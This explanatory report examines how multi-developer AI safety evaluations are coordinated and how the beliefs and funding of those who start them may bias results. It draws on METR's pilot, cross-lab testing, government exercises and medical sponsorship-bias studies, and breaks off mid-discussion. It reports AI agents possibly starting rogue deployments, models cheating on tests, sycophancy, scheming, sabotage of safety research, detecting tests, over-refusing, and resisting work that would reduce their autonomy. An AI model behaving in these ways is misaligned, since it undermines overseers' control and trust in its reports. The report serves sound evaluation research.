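# Independent Coordination of AI Developers' Safety Evaluations and the Influence of Those Who Start Them

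## Who does what in a coordinated safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation is a structured assessment of whether an AI system, or a company's use of it, could cause serious harm. An evaluator might ask a language model several hundred questions about dangerous viruses, have it try to break into a simulated computer network, or examine how a company supervises the AI agents it uses internally. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this work themselves. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, counted twelve companies that had published policies on how they would evaluate their models for severe risks.

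When a safety study spans several companies, an outside body coordinates the work on models that only their developers can access. The person or organisation that starts the study often has a published opinion on the question being tested. For example, a developer may be sure that its safeguards hold, a critic may expect them to fail, and a foundation may fund research on a danger it already considers urgent. How much this opinion can affect the result depends on which decisions its holder makes or influences.

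### From the question to the published report

Before anyone tests whether a new model could help an amateur break into a company's network, somebody has to decide which attackers and networks to consider, what success rate counts as dangerous, and what to conclude if the evidence is unclear. These choices make up the study's framing. The purpose of an evaluation "shapes every decision that follows", according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. When a company tests its own model, it sets the framing, usually through its safety policy. If an outsider starts the study, the outsider proposes the framing and the developers can decline to take part.

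The next step is the protocol, which sets out the full procedure: which tasks to include, how to word the prompts (the text the model receives), how many attempts to allow, and how to score the answers. The coordinator holds this document, though others may draft much of it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the line between developing a test and conducting it is sometimes blurred. The International Network considers it best practice to preregister, which means approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before connecting to the model.

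Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into prompts, tools and training to bring out what a model can do, and it can greatly change the result. In a network-attack test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this result as a warning against treating a score as the limit of a model's ability. The decision about when to stop therefore partly determines how dangerous the model appears. The people running the test make that decision, but the developer often influences it. OpenAI gives outside evaluators guidance on maximum elicitation and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through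 Codex, its own coding agent.

The developer has the most influence when the tests run, even if its staff run none of them. It chooses which version of the model the evaluators receive, for how long, and with which protections switched on. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside teams working on cybersecurity and biology tested versions of GPT-5 both with and without safety mitigations. A team with only the protected version would have learned how well the model refuses, but little about what it could do if the refusals failed.

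Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but scoring almost anything else is contentious. Evaluators increasingly give open-ended answers to a judge model, an AI model that marks them against a written rubric. The International Network advises evaluators to compare the judge model's marks with human marks on a representative sample. Human reviewers can also overturn an automatic score. METR measures a model by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that reviewers then judged some successes to have come from exploiting loopholes in the tests, and that excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

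Someone then has to interpret the results. OpenAI separates an evaluation, a particular test, from an assessment, the broader judgement of whether the evidence supports a conclusion about risk. A model that breaks into four out of ten simulated networks scores 40%, but nobody can tell from that score alone whether the company may release the model. There is less written guidance for this stage. The International Network's guide does not cover interpretation, but the draft guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* has a section on analysing and reporting results. In practice the developer decides what a result means for its product, and an outside body may draw its own conclusion from the same figures.

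The contract determines who decides what is published. OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under other agreements, the evaluator makes the final decision.

### Initiator, coordinator, participating developer

The initiator is the person or organisation that proposes, commissions or funds the study. The coordinator is the outside body that holds the protocol, deals with the developers, and collects or publishes the results. A participating developer is an AI company that runs the study on its own models or gives the coordinator access to them.

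One body can fill two of these roles. METR was both initiator and coordinator: it set out a plan for regular industry-wide assessments of the risk of losing control of AI systems in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), then coordinated the pilot and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies have been planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight. If such a body ran a study of its founders' models, the same companies would have founded the coordinator and have their models evaluated by it. When a company arranges outside tests of its own model, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, it is both initiator and participating developer, and there may be no coordinator in the sense used here.

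The literature has no settled name for this kind of study. Developers tend to call these studies "third-party assessments". Government institutes jointly tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) calls this a "joint testing exercise". People often say "audit" in conversation, but in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

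Buck, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that "third-party risk assessment" can describe many different activities. Of the several distinctions Buck draws among them, the one Buck suggests comes up most often is between generating facts and analysing evidence. A team generates facts when it measures whether a model can write malware, for example, and analyses evidence when it reads a company's risk report and asks whether the conclusions follow. The two activities require different skills, and Buck doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both. The distinction is useful here because an initiator's opinion can affect each activity differently. When a team generates facts, the opinion can affect which tasks it chooses and how much effort it puts into elicitation, while in analysis it can affect how the team weighs uncertain evidence.

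### Why developers test their own models

The simplest reason is that only the developer has the model. Developers test models months before releasing them, and knowledge of an unreleased model is commercially sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they have, and they discuss it by codename.

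Trade secrets and security can also limit outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, points out that repeating a company's tests exactly may reveal proprietary techniques or require technical infrastructure that the company cannot securely share. Some tests also need a model with its protections removed, which a developer will not give to a group with weak security. The Forum also counts internal teams' deep knowledge of their own systems as an advantage of internal testing, and notes that full replication takes a lot of time and computing power.

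OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, shows how these reasons combine. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerously capable in biology or hacking. This required large training runs aimed at the worst case, and OpenAI judged that few outsiders had the equipment or expertise. It ran the experiments itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. The assessors could criticise and improve the experiment, but they could not run a different one to see what it would find.

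These arguments all come from companies that stand to gain from keeping testing in-house, and some are stronger than others. The shortage of equipment is a real obstacle to a large training run, but much less of one to putting a set of questions to a finished model. Companies also do not always claim that they can do the testing alone. When the US government expanded its testing agreements with developers, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, had written that technology firms could not conduct evaluations tied to national security and public safety on their own.

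An outside coordinator should provide the independent assessment that a company cannot provide of itself. OpenAI describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation", the habit of finding what one hoped to find. A coordinator can also make results easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that assessors structure their research differently and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Using a single protocol and set of scoring rules removes some of that difficulty. A coordinator can also keep the test questions secret so that no developer trains a model on them, which is the idea behind a US government programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. However, UK AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and regards them as a snapshot of the system's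 capabilities and vulnerabilities.

### Three ways to divide the work

Under a common protocol, the coordinator sends the same instructions to every participating developer. Each developer follows them on its own models and returns the results, which keeps its secrets in-house. The developers generate the facts and the coordinator analyses them, which fits Buck's expectation that outsiders should produce only a small part of the facts in a serious risk analysis. The weakness is that the coordinator sees only what the companies send. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation can honestly report a low score, and the coordinator may never notice unless it obtains the full logs or repeats some of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to a decision threshold.

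In coordinator-run testing, the developers provide access to their models, and the coordinator runs the tests and controls the prompts, the effort and the scoring. METR worked this way in its 2026 pilot, as do government institutes when they test models before release. A mistaken or one-sided choice by the coordinator affects every company's results, whereas under a common protocol the companies' own engineers might have caught it. The coordinator still relies on each developer to provide the right model and to describe accurately how staff use it.

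Cross-testing has no coordinator, so no neutral party holds the protocol or settles disputes over what a result means. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's publicly available models, hoping to find problems that each company's tests had missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The two have since come close to a new deal, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A rival has expertise and computing power that most outside groups lack, and an obvious motive to look for faults. But it may be lenient because the other company is testing its model in return.

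### Money, access and conviction

A study can go wrong in any of these arrangements even if no one invents data. One possible cause can be present without the others, but discussions of independence tend not to distinguish them.

Money is a familiar source of influence, since an evaluator who depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and states that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline the payment. METR is funded by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it heavily uses the free model access they provide.

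Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside safety testing rests on companies' voluntary cooperation, so even an evaluator who gets free access and takes no fee may still fear losing access to the next model. Some evaluators are less exposed to this pressure. Buck reports that Redwood Research, for one, depends little on official relationships with developers and would survive losing them. In Europe, a code of practice removes some of the companies' discretion. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the gravest risks, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or reasonable efforts turn up no evaluator, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

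Prior conviction is a belief about the answer that someone holds before the study begins, and people can hold one without being paid or threatened. METR writes on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems broadly more capable than people. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and she told TIME that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. So an organisation can refuse company money and still have a definite view of the risk it measures, though having that view does not show that its measurements are wrong.

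An evaluator's convictions can push an evaluation towards alarm or reassurance. In the network-attack test, an evaluator who expects danger may keep refining the prompts until the model succeeds and report that success, while one who expects safety may stop after a few failures and report those. Both could defend each step to a colleague. An initiator's job doesn't reveal which way they lean. In September 2026, leading developers were themselves warning that their systems could endanger humanity, although one might expect a developer to lean towards reassurance. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what they stood to gain.

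Holding a view is not misconduct, but fabricating a result or burying an unwelcome one is, whatever the person believes. People who know enough to design a good test of network attacks have usually thought about whether a model could carry one out, so a rule that excluded everyone with an opinion would exclude most of the expertise. Convictions influence evaluations through choices that break no rule, so remedies for financial conflicts of interest do not address them. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard for independent evaluations, covers financial interests and convictions separately. One condition rules out company ownership, other significant business with the company, and payment that depends on the findings. Another asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations with differing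 viewpoints and to let them publish where their conclusions diverge.

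## How have evaluations across several developers been coordinated so far?

No published study appears to combine developers testing their own models, an outside body coordinating them, and an initiator who has already declared a view on the answer. The closest match is a proposal posted on an online forum, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*. It suggests that AI companies agree on one way of running open-source benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks that anyone can download, apply it to their current and retired models, and sign a joint report of the results. It also suggests that companies give their private tests to an outside organisation, which would keep the questions secret and distribute the scores.

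The post's precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because a strong rating is valuable to them. The comparison is weaker for unreleased AI models, which nobody can buy the way Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer.

Four exercises partly fit the description of independently coordinated evaluations across several developers. METR assessed four companies in early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, government institutes have run joint tests since 2024, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots with the AILuminate benchmark. METR's pilot comes closest. METR had already published its concern about losing control of AI systems, and the companies supplied much of the evidence themselves.

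### METR's pilot with four companies

METR settled much of the pilot's framing before it received evidence from any company. Its November 2025 plan was to establish whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control, meaning that AI systems act in ways people can no longer direct or stop. METR would assess each company periodically and combine the assessments into a public report. It told donors that the project could use about $5 million in 2026. The idea came from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, which METR considered a big step forward and wanted to extend to the rest of the industry.

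Most earlier evaluations had examined a single model around the time of its release, but METR chose to examine companies. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* (2026) describes this as a much more promising way to assess misalignment, the problem of a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. A company's engineers can use a model on their own code well before customers can use it, so a test at release may come too late to catch problems inside the company. To assess a company, METR had to know how staff used and supervised the model as well as what the model could do.

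The four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each gave METR access to the most capable model or models they were using internally, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly its systems were improving. METR reported that it had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in any of its previous outside evaluations.

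METR also wrote the questions, although the companies' caution limited what it could ask. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process at METR, writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that METR had to decide on the structure of its argument about risk first and then design questions to fill in the pieces. Every question needed a connection to misalignment that was immediately obvious to the companies. For example, METR could ask whether a model's design let it reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read, instead of in English. All four companies answered that they did not use such designs. METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although a detailed description might have revealed something METR had not thought of.

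METR's contacts at each company passed the answers up the hierarchy, and lawyers and communications staff looked at them before METR received what Cotra calls "a Very Official Response".

This questionnaire is the part of the pilot most like a common protocol. One outside body put questions to several developers, whose own staff supplied the facts. The questions were based on METR's theory of the danger, so a company had little chance to report a risk or a safeguard that the theory left out. Cotra regrets this and blames current industry norms, which make evaluators justify each piece of information they want to publish. She argues for far more openness, while a company lawyer would probably defend narrow questions as protection for trade secrets. Either way, a broader questionnaire would have needed the companies' agreement.

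In addition to using the answers, METR tested the models' capabilities on four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenge tasks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, which METR developed with the research group Epoch AI, an AI agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR also drew on public models, on the companies' published safety reports and on incidents that the companies had reported to it privately.

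METR then sorted the evidence into six key facts under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation. "Means" covered what harmful actions agents could take, "motive" whether they might attempt them, and "opportunity" whether the attempts could succeed against the company's safeguards. METR also had to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. For motive, it gave little weight to benchmarks that measure how often a model misbehaves, or to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. It relied more on incidents from real use and on cases where models cheated in its own tests.

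METR's choice is defensible, since a model may behave differently in a staged scenario than on real tasks. But other evaluators rely heavily on staged scenarios, including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in the studies described below. An assessor who trusted such scenarios more could have reached different conclusions about the models' motives from the same evidence.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its safeguards, with access to internal systems. METR reports that an Anthropic staff member started this collaboration separately from the pilot, and that METR then used the findings in the report. METR therefore had closer evidence about Anthropic's safeguards than about those of the other three companies. METR's website now lists a similar exercise at OpenAI.

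METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

The first part of this conclusion, that agents could plausibly start something, required examples of the necessary abilities. The second part, that they could not make it robust, required METR to be confident that its tests had brought out the models' best performance and that the companies had described their safeguards accurately. A critic who expects danger would therefore question the second part, while a company confident in its safeguards would ask how broadly METR uses "plausibly". METR considers its evidence strong enough to state a limit on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects needed.

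Each company received a private report on itself and then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the public report is over 300 pages long and calls it the first independent assessment of loss-of-control risk across the industry. No company had the right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of any non-public information.

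The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR published on 19 May, about three months after the window opened and roughly six months after the progress report that announced the plan. Removing confidential details took up much of the time after the window closed. Cotra writes that for months only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When METR could finally talk to a wider circle of colleagues, those colleagues raised many new considerations and ways of framing the problem. By then it was late for an outsider to object that METR had asked the wrong question.

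Because companies could withdraw silently, a reader of the report cannot tell whether another developer declined an invitation or left partway through. This also makes it hard to know how representative the four companies were. METR names Amazon alongside these four as a partner in piloting risk assessments, but Amazon is not among the participants in the report. It may have joined a different exercise. METR can evaluate some models without their developers' help, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen, but only if the public can already use them.

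METR designed the pilot to be repeated because it expected the risk to grow within months. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another exercise for August to October 2026. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. With a single participant, METR could go deeper into one question, but it had no other company's results for comparison.

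METR has also published a proposal for how developers could work with it to produce evidence for the public. It explains how to analyse a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's progress. If several developers ran these analyses themselves under METR's instructions, the result would be very close to the kind of study that does not yet exist.

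### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 without a coordinator, so each company was an initiator, a tester and a participating developer. They published separate reports on the same day in August.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) identifies one potential shortfall, which is that the companies tested only models that were already public. Any serious fault a rival found had already reached users, and the finding came too late to affect the release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* reports that the companies gave each other special access to versions with fewer safeguards. With fewer external filters blocking requests or answers, testers could see more of how the models themselves behaved. GPT-5 was not included because OpenAI had not yet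 released it when the tests ran.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It checked them for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to help with harmful requests. It also examined whether they would report wrongdoing by the people they worked for, try to avoid being replaced, or undermine safety tests and human oversight. Much of the work used simulated situations. An AI agent built on Anthropic's own model, Claude, created a scenario and played the user, the OpenAI model responded, and another version of Claude scored the conversation.

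OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas: the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should follow its developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them; jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards; hallucination, stating false information as fact; and scheming, covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's. OpenAI scored many of the answers automatically. In the hallucination tests, it distinguished correct answers, wrong answers and refusals.

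The way a scoring rule treats wrong answers and refusals can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model answers only 30 of 100 factual questions and gets 20 right, while another answers 90 and gets 50 right. The first model looks safer because it made 10 false statements and the second made 40. But it also gave 30 fewer correct answers, so a user who wants information may prefer the second. A company can defend either ranking, and it may find the one that suits its own product more natural.

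OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests. It credited them with recognising their own uncertainty but said that so many refusals made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. OpenAI also found that the Claude models followed the instruction hierarchy well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

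Anthropic was mainly concerned that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to cooperate with harmful requests in its simulations. It also found some sycophancy in every model from both companies except o3. OpenAI's report, by contrast, warned of models that refused too often. These findings do not contradict each other, because the companies tested different models on different tasks, but someone who read only one report would have a rather different idea of what had gone wrong than someone who read only the other.

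Anthropic and OpenAI each published results that reflected well on the other's models. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude Sonnet 4 tied with o3 for the lowest rate of scheming. Publishing a result that favours a rival is better evidence of good faith than a general promise of objectivity.

A tester can report results fairly and still have chosen tests that suit its own models. Anthropic and OpenAI had each developed their tests alongside their own models and knew how to get the best from them. Anthropic warned that its familiarity with Claude made exact comparisons difficult, and OpenAI also cautioned against treating the results as directly comparable. Anthropic also used Claude as both simulated user and judge, and a judge model may prefer answers that resemble its own.

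A coordinator could have separated these effects with fairly little work by running both companies' tests on all six models and having a third company's model, or human reviewers, rescore a sample of the conversations. If the rescoring had changed the rankings, readers would have known that part of the result came from the judge. Without this step, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two reports comes from the models and how much from the companies that tested them.

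### Governments as coordinators

Government institutes have been more cautious and have concentrated on testing methods. The group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The tests covered the model's general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its tendency to make false statements about a text it was given.

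The institutes found that small differences in their own methods could change the results, even though they were testing the same model on the same subjects. No institute had a commercial interest in a high or low score. The differences came from analytic freedom, the range of defensible choices open to anyone setting up a test.

Singapore's institute coordinated a second exercise in 2025, on whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A judge model and human annotators both marked the answers.

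Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the judge model varied with the language and the type of harm. This is a problem for any coordinator that wants to use the same judge model throughout. If the model misses harmful advice in Telugu that it would catch in English, the published score will make the Telugu answers look safer than they are. Human annotators can catch the error, but only in languages they speak, and an international network can find annotators for the languages it needs more easily than a single company or institute can.

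A third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and put less emphasis on particular models' results.

This emphasis on method makes cooperation easier, because no government has to defend a ranking that embarrasses a company based in its country, and nobody has to agree on what level of risk is acceptable. But the exercises give little help to someone deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. The first two exercises also used downloadable models, which the institutes could test without a developer's permission, so they avoided the hardest part of METR's pilot, which was getting companies to give access to their unreleased systems.

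A single institute can examine a developer's systems more deeply if the company cooperates. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and of OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played the part of a research assistant inside an AI company, and the institute looked for signs that it would sabotage safety research. The study found initial evidence that the pre-release model does not tend to do this, although models often refused to help with some research, such as work that would reduce a model's autonomy.

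The same outside tester gave scenarios to all four models, whereas the 2025 exchange between the companies had no such tester. The balance was still uneven, since three of the models were Anthropic's, including the only unreleased one. The institute had also built its test environment on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. An outside tester that uses a developer's software can also adopt the developer's assumptions, though the use of Petri does not show any bias towards Anthropic.

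The institute also checked whether the models could recognise a test, because a model that detects one might behave better than usual. It asked them to distinguish records of ordinary use from records produced by its test environment, and their accuracy was close to chance. This makes the reassuring result more credible, but the institute noted that awareness of testing still complicated its findings, that it had tried only a limited set of scenarios, and that it had not looked at routes to harm other than the sabotage of safety research.

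### AILuminate and the consortium model

MLCommons, a consortium whose founding members include Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, released the AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. It was already known for benchmarks that compare the speed of AI hardware. Staff from technology companies developed AILuminate with academics and other specialists, so some companies helped write a test that might be used to grade their own products.

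AILuminate measures how a chatbot responds to prompts that invite a harmful answer. The first version had twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, privacy, hate, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. MLCommons wrote 24,000 English prompts, published half for developers to practise on, and kept the other half secret for official grading. A group of evaluator models classifies each response by whether it breaks the benchmark's written standard.

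The grade depends mainly on how the chatbot compares with a reference system, which MLCommons derives from existing models. A chatbot is "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many unacceptable responses as the reference, "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many, "Fair" if it gives up to three times as many, and "Poor" if it gives more than that. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, which requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses be unacceptable.

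Suppose the reference system gives 20 unacceptable responses to 1,000 prompts. A chatbot that gives 9 is then "Very Good", one that gives 25 is "Good", and one that gives 50 is "Fair". If MLCommons later adopted a safer reference that gave only 10, the chatbot with 9 would drop to "Good" without having changed. An advantage of a relative scale is that companies do not need to agree on how many harmful responses society should tolerate. But it makes the consortium's choice of reference important, because that choice determines which grade the same behaviour receives.

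Of the four exercises, AILuminate most completely separates developers from the scoring of their own models. The rules are public, the official prompts are secret, and the same evaluator models assess every chatbot. The industry's influence comes earlier, when members help choose the hazards and define an acceptable response. AILuminate tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers to individual prompts, whereas METR examined whether agents inside a company could escape its control. METR could therefore find a company worrying even if its chatbot had an excellent AILuminate grade.

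### Who made each decision

In this table, blocking publication means stopping a whole report, and the right to remove particular details appears separately.

| Exercise | Started it | Framed it | Ran it | Scored it | Interpreted it | Could block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, 2026 | METR | METR, within the limits of what companies would answer | METR ran the tests; companies answered a questionnaire about their own systems | METR | METR | No company could block the public report; each could withdraw before approving its non-public information, or have such details removed |
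| OpenAI and Anthropic exercise, 2025 | Both companies | Each company, for its own tests | Each company, on the other's models | Each company, partly with judge models | Each company, in its own report | Each company controlled its own report; neither reported a veto over the other's |
| Government institutes' joint tests, from 2024 | The institutes | The institutes, with a few taking the lead | The institutes | The institutes; judge models and human annotators in the language tests | The institutes, mainly as lessons about method | The institutes; developers of downloadable models had no contractual say |
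| AILuminate, from 2024 | MLCommons | MLCommons, with staff from member companies | MLCommons for official grades; developers can practise on the public prompts | MLCommons' evaluator models | MLCommons, through its grading scale | MLCommons, for official grades |

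## How much do the interests and beliefs of those who start a study change its results?

Measuring how much initiators influence results requires many studies of similar questions, some started by people with a stake in the answer and some by people without one. Coordinated AI evaluations do not offer that yet. The four exercises that come closest covered different questions about different models, so nobody can tell from them how much METR's concern about losing control, or a company's confidence in its own product, affected the findings. Most of the measured evidence comes from medicine, psychotherapy and animal research, which have enough studies for a proper comparison.

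### When the manufacturer pays

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies to favour the interests of whoever pays for them. Researchers have examined it most closely in trials of drugs and medical devices, because the manufacturers fund or run so many of them. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Each paper compared industry-sponsored studies with others, and together they covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

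Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.17 to 1.37. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The gap was slightly wider for the studies' overall conclusions, which were 1.34 times as likely to favour the product in sponsored studies (1.19 to 1.51).

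Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored studies and others in how they assigned patients to groups, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. Sloppy methods therefore do not explain the gap, and the reviewers concluded that the bias comes from something the standard checklists for rating trials do not cover. For example, a company could run a trial well but compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's.

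Trials are expensive, so a company may pay for them only when earlier work has made a product look promising. Sponsored trials would then succeed more often even if nobody biased them.

That explanation works less well for another of the review's findings. Conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), though this estimate comes from only six papers. If the two agreed in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. A trial can measure a small benefit correctly and its authors can still recommend the drug more strongly than that benefit justifies, so a reader who checks only the data will miss the problem.

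The tobacco industry provides a more extreme case. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking does not harm health. Twenty-nine of those 39 had authors who had received money from the tobacco industry or taken part in activities it sponsored.

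Two trained assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. After allowing for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that an industry tie multiplied the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion by 88.4. If one in ten independent reviews reached this conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 88 would imply that about nine in ten industry-affiliated reviews did. The confidence interval runs from 16.4 to 476.5, so the estimate is very imprecise, but even the low end is a very large effect.

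These articles reviewed published studies. The reviewers decided which studies to trust, and that left plenty of room for a preferred answer. Barnes and Bero could not establish whether the money changed anyone's mind. The industry may simply have found and paid people who already doubted the danger, in which case much of the effect came from whom it chose to pay.

Drug reviews show a milder version of the pattern. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40% of the industry-supported analyses recommended the drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others. This difference could have been due to chance, but the same researchers had earlier found a statistically significant difference when they matched analyses closely by drug and disease.

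Involving outsiders may reduce a sponsor's influence on the results, depending on what the outsiders do. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80.1% of those that also had other funders. They favoured the sponsor in 92.7% of trials where only industry staff analysed the data and in 87.4% of those where others did some or all of the analysis. This second difference is smaller and could be due to chance. An outside coordinator who analyses whatever AI developers send in is in much the same position as those outside analysts, who worked on data from trials that a company had helped to plan. The trial findings are associations, however, and a company may prefer to fund a trial alone when it is already confident of the result.

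### Conviction without payment

The allegiance effect is the association between researchers' prior belief in a view and results that support it. The classic example is psychotherapy research, where many of the people who run trials have spent years developing or teaching one of the therapies, and therapists always know which therapy they are giving.

Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, examined 29 comparisons between treatments. They rated each researcher's preference three times, once from the researcher's publications, once from the opinions of colleagues who knew the researcher well, and once from the researcher's own answers. Together, the three ratings accounted for 69% of the variance in outcomes, meaning which treatment did better and by how much. This figure is probably too high, because with only 29 comparisons, three ratings can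 fit the outcomes closely partly by chance, and colleagues who rated a researcher may have known how the trials had turned out.

Later work on larger samples suggests a much smaller effect. In *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013) pooled 30 meta-analyses, which are studies that statistically combine the results of earlier ones. They found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome, which corresponds to about 7% of the variance, and called this a moderate effect.

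They also found that people doing a meta-analysis were more likely to find allegiance bias if they already believed in it, as the blog post *allegiance effects* (2016) points out. These believers are perhaps the nearest parallel to a critic who starts an AI safety study, because they were looking for a problem they already thought was real and had no obvious financial reason to find it.

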